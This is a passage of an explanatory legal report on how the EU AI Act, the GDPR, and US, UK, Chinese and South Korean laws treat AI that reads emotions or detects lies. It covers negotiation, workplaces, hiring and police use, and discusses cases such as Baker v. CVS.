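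This test probably would not prohibit most uses of tells in bargaining. A buyer who pays $100 for a mixer instead of $60 because software detected their eagerness has lost $40, and the seller may have done nothing except name a price. A lender that uses the panic in a caller's voice to rush them into a ruinous loan is much closer to breaking the law, especially if it targets people who are already in debt. Tiredness is not among the listed vulnerabilities, so an agent that waited for a buyer to tire would break the law only if its technique was manipulative or deceptive and the harm was significant.

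### High-risk systems and lie detectors

Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Suppliers must assess and reduce a system's risks, show that it is accurate enough for its purpose, and design it so that people can oversee it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of high-risk emotion recognition, including call-centre software that reads customers' voices, police body cameras that flag an aggressive posture, and a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood. Adding a human reviewer does not remove the classification. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as most emotion readers probably do. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026),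 authorities will probably use the final guidelines as a benchmark even though they will not be binding.

Lie detectors have their own high-risk categories, one for the police and one for migration and border agencies. The Commission's draft includes polygraphs, voice stress analysis, pupil measurement and software that reads brief facial expressions. An automated interview like iBorderCtrl's would belong in the border category.

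These categories cover only public authorities and those acting for them. A lie detector that a company uses on its suppliers is therefore high-risk only if it also counts as emotion recognition. The draft says it may, because some lie detectors treat fear as a sign of lying. But the detector's maker could argue that its network goes straight from video to "deceptive" without inferring any emotion. A regulator could reply that the network still infers an intention to deceive, and the draft does not settle the question.

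### What applies in December 2026?

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
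| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition and for police and border lie detectors | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus left the emotion ban unchanged. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

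Some products may avoid the high-risk rules for much longer. If a supplier lawfully puts an emotion reader on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to that product only after its design changes significantly. The Omnibus lets the supplier keep selling new copies of the same model in the meantime. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though a supplier that keeps improving its software may lose the exemption. The bans apply to older products too.

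For most companies that use AI to read customers, the main AI Act duty in force is therefore to tell customers they are doing so. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that companies must give people this information clearly and no later than their first exposure to the system, so a seller who mentions it only at the end of a call is too late. The law firm William Fry, in *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*, says the duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk. But a notice does not make an otherwise illegal use lawful, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in its *EU AI Act update*.

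The duty to inform falls on deployers, the organisations or people who decide whether and how to use a system. Private, non-professional use is exempt, so a shopper who used smart glasses to read a car dealer would not have to tell the dealer. A deployer outside the EU has the duty if the system's output is used inside the EU. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a seller in Chicago reads a buyer in Lyon, because the buyer is in the EU but the seller uses the output in the United States.

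As of early December 2026, no fine or order under the emotion ban appears to be public. A large company that breaks the ban could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the Act, and delays in setting them up may partly explain the lack of cases. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise an AI lab that sold an emotion reader built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up that built one on another company's model.

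### What does data protection law add?

The Omnibus also left the GDPR in force alongside the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

A recording of an identifiable buyer, an estimate of their pulse and the label "anxious" are all personal data, even if the label is wrong. A company needs a legal basis to process them, such as consent or a legitimate interest. It must explain its purpose, collect no more data than it needs, and let people see their data. It must also assess the risks beforehand if the processing is likely to seriously affect people's rights. Budapest Bank was fined for breaching several of these duties years before the AI Act applied.

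Lawyers can disagree about whether emotional readings get the GDPR's stricter protection for sensitive data. The GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive only when an organisation uses them to identify someone. A program that detects anger in a caller's voice without identifying the caller may therefore process biometric data under the AI Act but not sensitive biometric data under the GDPR.

But health data are also sensitive, and a pulse reading or a label such as "depressed" may reveal something about a person's health. The Court of Justice has interpreted the sensitive categories broadly. In 2022 it held that they include information that reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly. If the stricter rules for sensitive data apply, a legitimate interest is not enough, and a company will usually need explicit consent.

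Consent must also be freely given, and an employee can rarely refuse an employer freely. A buyer who can go to another seller has more choice, but not if the seller treats a refusal as a sign that the buyer has something to hide.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically rejecting a job applicant could have such an effect, while charging slightly more for a mixer probably would not. A separate EU directive covers police investigations and allows police to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

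### Five cases

| Use | Position under the AI Act | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent reads a supplier's representative on a video call | Probably allowed, but disputed | The company must tell the representative and follow the GDPR |
| A call centre reads its staff | Banned, with narrow exceptions | The ban is in force |
| The same centre reads its customers | Allowed | The centre must tell customers and follow the GDPR |
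| An employer reads a job applicant | Banned, with narrow exceptions | The ban is in force |
| Police look for signs of lying in a suspect | Allowed if EU or national law permits it | High-risk rules do not apply yet |

The supplier's representative is a disputed case because they are at work during the call. The Commission defines a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks for their employer, which would include the call. It also says the ban covers software that monitors emotions in a team's video meetings, even if the aim is to prevent conflict.

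The better argument is probably that the ban does not apply, because the agent's owner is not the representative's employer. The ban is meant to address the imbalance of power at work, and the Commission lets companies use emotion recognition on customers, many of whom are also at work when they call. But none of the Commission's examples of emotion recognition involves a negotiator from another company. Its allowance for systems that happen to film workers would not cover the agent, which reads the representative on purpose. A small supplier that depends on one large buyer could also argue that the imbalance of power is as great as between an employer and an employee.

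If the reading is lawful, the representative must also know that they are dealing with an AI agent, unless this is obvious. The emotion recognition rules would not apply to an agent that used only the representative's offers and written messages.

A call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices or webcams. The Commission allows one exception, which the text of the Act does not mention, for personal training, if the human resources department never sees the results and they have no effect on the employee's job. A manager who used the results to decide on a promotion would break the rule.

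A centre might instead rate staff by how quickly their customers calm down. Such a system would infer the customers' emotions, not the staff's, so it would probably fall outside the ban. But AI that evaluates workers has its own high-risk category, and the GDPR would still apply to both customers and staff.

The Commission explicitly allows call centres to use software that detects customers' anger or impatience, for example to help staff cope with such callers. Its 2026 draft adds that this software will be high-risk even if a centre uses it only for statistics on customer satisfaction. Calls also contain the employee's voice, so the centre needs to keep the software from detecting its staff's emotions.

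The ban protects job applicants from the selection stage until the end of any probationary period, and then as employees. Which systems infer emotions is disputed. HireVue's old method used facial expressions to help predict job performance directly. A supplier of a similar tool could argue that the tool never infers an emotion because it outputs only a score. That argument is much weaker if part of the score is called "enthusiasm", because the Commission says companies can't escape the ban by referring to attitudes instead of emotions. On the Commission's reading, the ban doesn't cover a tool that scores only a transcript, though recruitment software is a separate high-risk category.

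The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education, so it does not protect a suspect in a police interview. The police still need permission in EU or national law to use a lie detector, because the Act's high-risk classification does not authorise its use. If the law permits a system for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, the Act does not require the police to tell the suspect about it.

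The Commission's draft also describes software that transcribes interviews and flags changes in tone without judging whether the speaker is truthful. The software would not count as a lie detector, though it might count as emotion recognition. But a detective could easily take each flag as a sign of lying.

### Too weak or too strict?

Critics who want a broader ban point out that the science behind emotion recognition is no stronger outside the workplace. In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on AI that infers emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health care. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that would also have covered police and border agencies. The final Act instead classified those agencies' emotion recognition systems as high-risk.

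The Act's own reasoning provides a strong case for extending the ban to police and border guards. If unreliable readings and an imbalance of power justify a ban at work, they also seem to justify one in a police station, where a suspect has even less power and a mistake can do more harm. Supporters of the high-risk approach can reply that it forces suppliers to test their systems and lets authorities keep any that prove useful, but that argument is weaker while the high-risk rules remain postponed.

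A ban on reading customers' emotions is harder to justify, since many readings lead only to an apology or a transfer to another employee. But the duty to inform customers may do little for someone who has no other way to reach their bank. The European Commission warns that people increasingly encounter emotion recognition without knowing it.

Other critics object that the rules catch harmless or helpful tools. A company may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout, even to lighten the workload of anyone affected. A smartwatch that tells only its wearer that they seem sad is high-risk under the Commission's draft, and heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* expects this example to cause debate in the wearables industry. An app that infers the same sadness from the wearer's diary would not count as emotion recognition.

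The burnout ban is easier to defend than the smartwatch classification. An employer that learned a worker was close to burnout could reduce their workload, but it could also pass them over for promotion, and the worker might never find out which reading was responsible. A watch that shows its readings only to the wearer does not create that risk. The Commission's allowance for personal training already depends on who sees the results, and a similar test could separate tools that inform the wearer from those that inform someone with power over the wearer.

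## What do laws outside the European Union say?

Outside the European Union, most laws on reading tells protect employees and job applicants, and few would stop a seller from using software to read a buyer. The United States has no general law on emotion recognition. The rules for companies there depend on the state and on whether the software judges honesty, emotion or something else.

### Lie detectors at work

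The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on employees or job applicants. Under federal regulations published on eCFR, an employer also may not ask about the results of a test that someone else gave. The Act permits polygraphs in limited circumstances, but no other type of lie detector. Government employers are exempt, so police departments can screen applicants with EyeDetect.

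Voice stress analysis always counts as a lie detector under these regulations, even if nobody uses it to give an opinion on honesty. Any other "similar device" counts only if someone uses it, or its results, to give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty. A recruiter who judged applicants by PolygrAI's "deception risk" score would probably break the law, although a court might first have to decide whether a program that analyses ordinary video is similar to a polygraph. An "enthusiasm" score from the same video would probably be legal under the Act. EU law is almost the reverse, because its workplace ban applies to inferring emotions and may not cover a lie detector that infers none.

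The regulations also forbid bluffing with a polygraph. An employer may not attach a worker to a polygraph without testing them, leave a polygraph in the interview room, or hint that one might be used. It is unclear whether this would cover a fake "deception risk" screen, because the rule mentions only polygraphs. The Act doesn't protect customers, so it doesn't stop a seller from trying the same bluff on them.

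### Massachusetts and the suit against CVS

Massachusetts has a broader law, *Section 19B*, which bans employers from using any device or written examination "for the purpose of purporting to assist in" detecting deception or verifying truthfulness. The word "purporting" means that a test can be illegal even if it doesn't work. An applicant's consent is no defence, and job application forms must carry a notice that lie-detector tests are unlawful. People who sue successfully get at least $500 for each violation.

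Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021 and had to take a HireVue video interview. He didn't get the job, and he sued. He alleged that software from Affectiva had tracked expressions such as smiles and smirks, and that his "employability score" partly reflected his "innate sense of integrity and honor" (HR Dive, 2024). He also alleged that HireVue had claimed its interviews could help with "lie detection" and "screen out embellishers", according to *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

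In *Baker v. CVS Health Corp* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Baker's case. CVS had argued that the missing notice had not concretely harmed him, but the judge replied that the notice would have "primed him to view the interview more critically". The parties tentatively settled that July, so no court decided whether the interview was a lie-detector test, or even whether software had analysed Baker's face. HireVue says it had stopped using facial analysis ten months before he applied.

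A later case against JPMorgan Chase, also over a HireVue interview, had the opposite result. The court dismissed the lie-detector claim in October 2025 because the applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, had not plausibly shown that the bank used the interview to assess truthfulness. Under this reading of the law, an employer's purpose matters more than what the tool can do. Even an IQ test would probably be illegal if an employer gave it in the belief that people with certain scores are liars, according to the ruling as quoted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (2026) scheduled Saint Cyr's appeal for 28 July 2026. *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026) reported that the judges appeared doubtful that the tool was a lie detector. No decision appears to be public yet.

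Amazon lost a similar argument over a questionnaire about work habits. HR Dive reports that in February 2026 a judge let an applicant's claim proceed because Amazon had told applicants that it "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to "fabricate". So a questionnaire may count as a lie detector while an AI-scored video interview does not, if only the questionnaire's owner has said it looks for dishonesty. This gives employers and suppliers a reason to choose their words carefully. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which counts dozens of class actions under the Massachusetts law, advises employers to avoid suppliers that advertise "deception detection" or "honesty scoring", which an employer could do without changing what its software measures.

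Suing over the notice alone may also be getting harder. In December 2025 a state judge dismissed a group of such cases because the applicants had shown no tangible harm, according to *Judge* (Murphy, 2025).

### Polygraph evidence in court

American courts are also wary of lie detectors. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded an early blood-pressure test for deception because it lacked general scientific acceptance. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting that there was no consensus that such evidence is reliable. Some states, including New Jersey, admit polygraph results if both sides agreed to this before the test. A New Jersey jury therefore heard that Emmanuel Mervilus had failed his test. New Mexico can admit polygraph results without such an agreement.

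A "deception risk" score would probably meet the same resistance, so a seller who accused a buyer of fraud would need other evidence. But rules of evidence do not affect how the seller uses the score while bargaining.

### Consent in Illinois and California

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects customers as well as workers. Before a private company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must explain the purpose in writing and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. The Act exempts many banks and other financial companies.

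It is unclear how far Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers emotion recognition. Software that codes facial movements usually locates the corners of the eyes and mouth, which closely resembles the scanning of face geometry that the Act covers. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court based in California held that the Act covers only data that can identify someone. Illinois courts don't have to follow that ruling. Pulse software that only averages skin colour and voice software that measures pitch without making a voiceprint are more likely to fall outside the Act. Since 2020, a separate Illinois law has required employers to explain how AI will analyse video recordings of job interviews and to get applicants' consent.

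A California law from the 1970s, section 637.3 of the Penal Code, forbids using a system that examines someone's voice stress patterns to determine whether their statements are true, unless they have consented in writing beforehand. It is not limited to employers and applies directly to bargaining. The oven's seller would need the buyer's written consent before using such a system to check whether $45,000 was really the limit. The section would not stop the seller from checking the buyer's face for the same purpose, or from using software that only labels the buyer's voice "anxious".

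### New state laws

From 1 January 2027, California will ban employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states. The governor signed the law, AB 1883, on 30 September 2026, along with three others on AI and surveillance at work. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on using biometric data to predict emotions. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) notes that the law also covers public employers and sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation. If a court counted one violation per employee, a call centre that used such a tool on 2,000 agents would owe at most $1 million, a small fraction of the maximum fine under the EU's ban.

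AB 1883 also bans AI tools that collect "neural data", meaning information from measuring activity in the central or peripheral nervous system. Skin conductance might qualify, because peripheral nerves control the sweat glands, but an employer could argue that it measures sweat rather than nerve activity.

Other new laws regulate decisions rather than emotional readings. California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. This year Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one on automated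 decision-making, CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Connecticut has joined the states that require employers to disclose some uses of AI, according to Nutter's *The Latest in Labor, Employment + Benefits* (2026).

Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that use an algorithm to set prices from a consumer's personal data to display a notice saying so. A judge rejected a challenge to the law in October 2025, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). A store whose software raised the price of a mixer when a shopper looked eager would probably have to display the notice. If the software only labeled the shopper "eager" and a salesperson then set the price, the store might not have to. The bakery would get no notice, because the law protects only people buying for personal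 or household use. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, is an antitrust law aimed mainly at competitors who use a common pricing algorithm.

Congress has not overridden these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so employers still have to follow these laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

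### Must the software work?

No general American law requires emotion-reading AI to be accurate, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims. In 2023 it warned that unsupported claims about the accuracy of technology that uses biometric information can count as deceptive. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its software for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the software was 53% accurate in a test on general-purpose content. The same reasoning could apply to a company that claimed 92% accuracy at reading callers' emotions and couldn't support it.

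But the FTC chooses its cases, and complaints about hiring software have had little visible effect. EPIC's 2019 complaint about HireVue led to no public penalty. The American Civil Liberties Union has since asked the FTC to review Aon's assessments, saying they are biased against people with autism or mental health disabilities. Aon says its tools meet industry best practices.

### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

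The UK has no specific ban on emotion recognition, but its version of the GDPR applies to companies that use it on customers as well as to employers that use it on staff. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, warned organisations against emotion analysis and said the technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". It also said it had not yet seen an emotion AI product that met data protection requirements. Its 2024 guidance on biometrics mainly concerns systems that identify people. In its 2025 strategy for AI and biometrics, the office listed inferring emotions and intentions among the emerging risks it would examine. The 2022 warning strongly suggests that the regulator would disapprove of the oven seller's software, but it is not a ruling that such software is illegal.

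China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, treats biometric identification data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent to use it. Article 24 also forbids companies from using automated decision-making to charge individuals unreasonably different prices. That rule comes closer than most of these laws to covering the mixer example, although much depends on what counts as unreasonable. Separate rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025, but they concern identifying people, so they probably don't apply to software that reads an expression without identifying anyone.

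In July 2026 China also brought in rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence so they could step in when someone was in distress. A law meant to prevent manipulation can therefore encourage more emotion reading. The rules probably don't cover an ordinary sales agent, because it offers no continuing emotional relationship.

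South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, does not specifically ban emotion recognition. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" uses, including hiring, loan decisions and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations. Selling household goods, such as an oven, is not among them. A company must tell users in advance if its service runs on generative AI, so a buyer would know that they were bargaining with AI but not necessarily that it was reading their face. South Korean privacy law gives biometric data extra protection mainly when a company uses the data to identify someone.

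### Which approach would protect a negotiator?

Suppose the oven's seller and buyer are both in the United States, and the seller's software reads the buyer's face and voice on a video call.

| Approach | Example | Would it protect the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a setting | California's AB 1883 | No, because the buyer doesn't work for the seller |
| Ban a use | Employee Polygraph Protection Act | No, for the same reason |
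| Require consent | California's voice stress law | Only if the software uses the buyer's voice to judge truthfulness |
| Require disclosure | New York's pricing law | No, because the buyer is a business |
| Require support for accuracy claims | FTC powers | Only indirectly, by discouraging false advertising |

Banning the software in a particular setting, such as the workplace, is relatively easy to enforce because an inspector can find out whether an employer has it. But negotiations can happen anywhere, so banning a particular use could reach further, depending on the wording. A ban on judging honesty would not cover software that labels someone "likely to accept", which may be more useful to a seller than the label "lying". A ban on using emotional readings to set prices would cover that label, but would be hard to enforce against a salesperson who had only glanced at a screen.

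Requiring consent protects buyers less if sellers can treat a refusal as a sign of eagerness. Requiring disclosure has a similar weakness, but it lets buyers switch to email.

Requiring proof of accuracy would remove the products that lose sales by guessing wrong. It would still allow tools that read buyers correctly, and in the mixer example, perfectly accurate labels leave buyers with no gain. Lawmakers would therefore have more reason to limit how sellers use a tool that passed the test.

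Two companies can also agree by contract not to analyse the faces or voices of each other's negotiators. Either could break the agreement without the other noticing, so the contract would need to include a way to check, such as a right to inspect the software used on calls.
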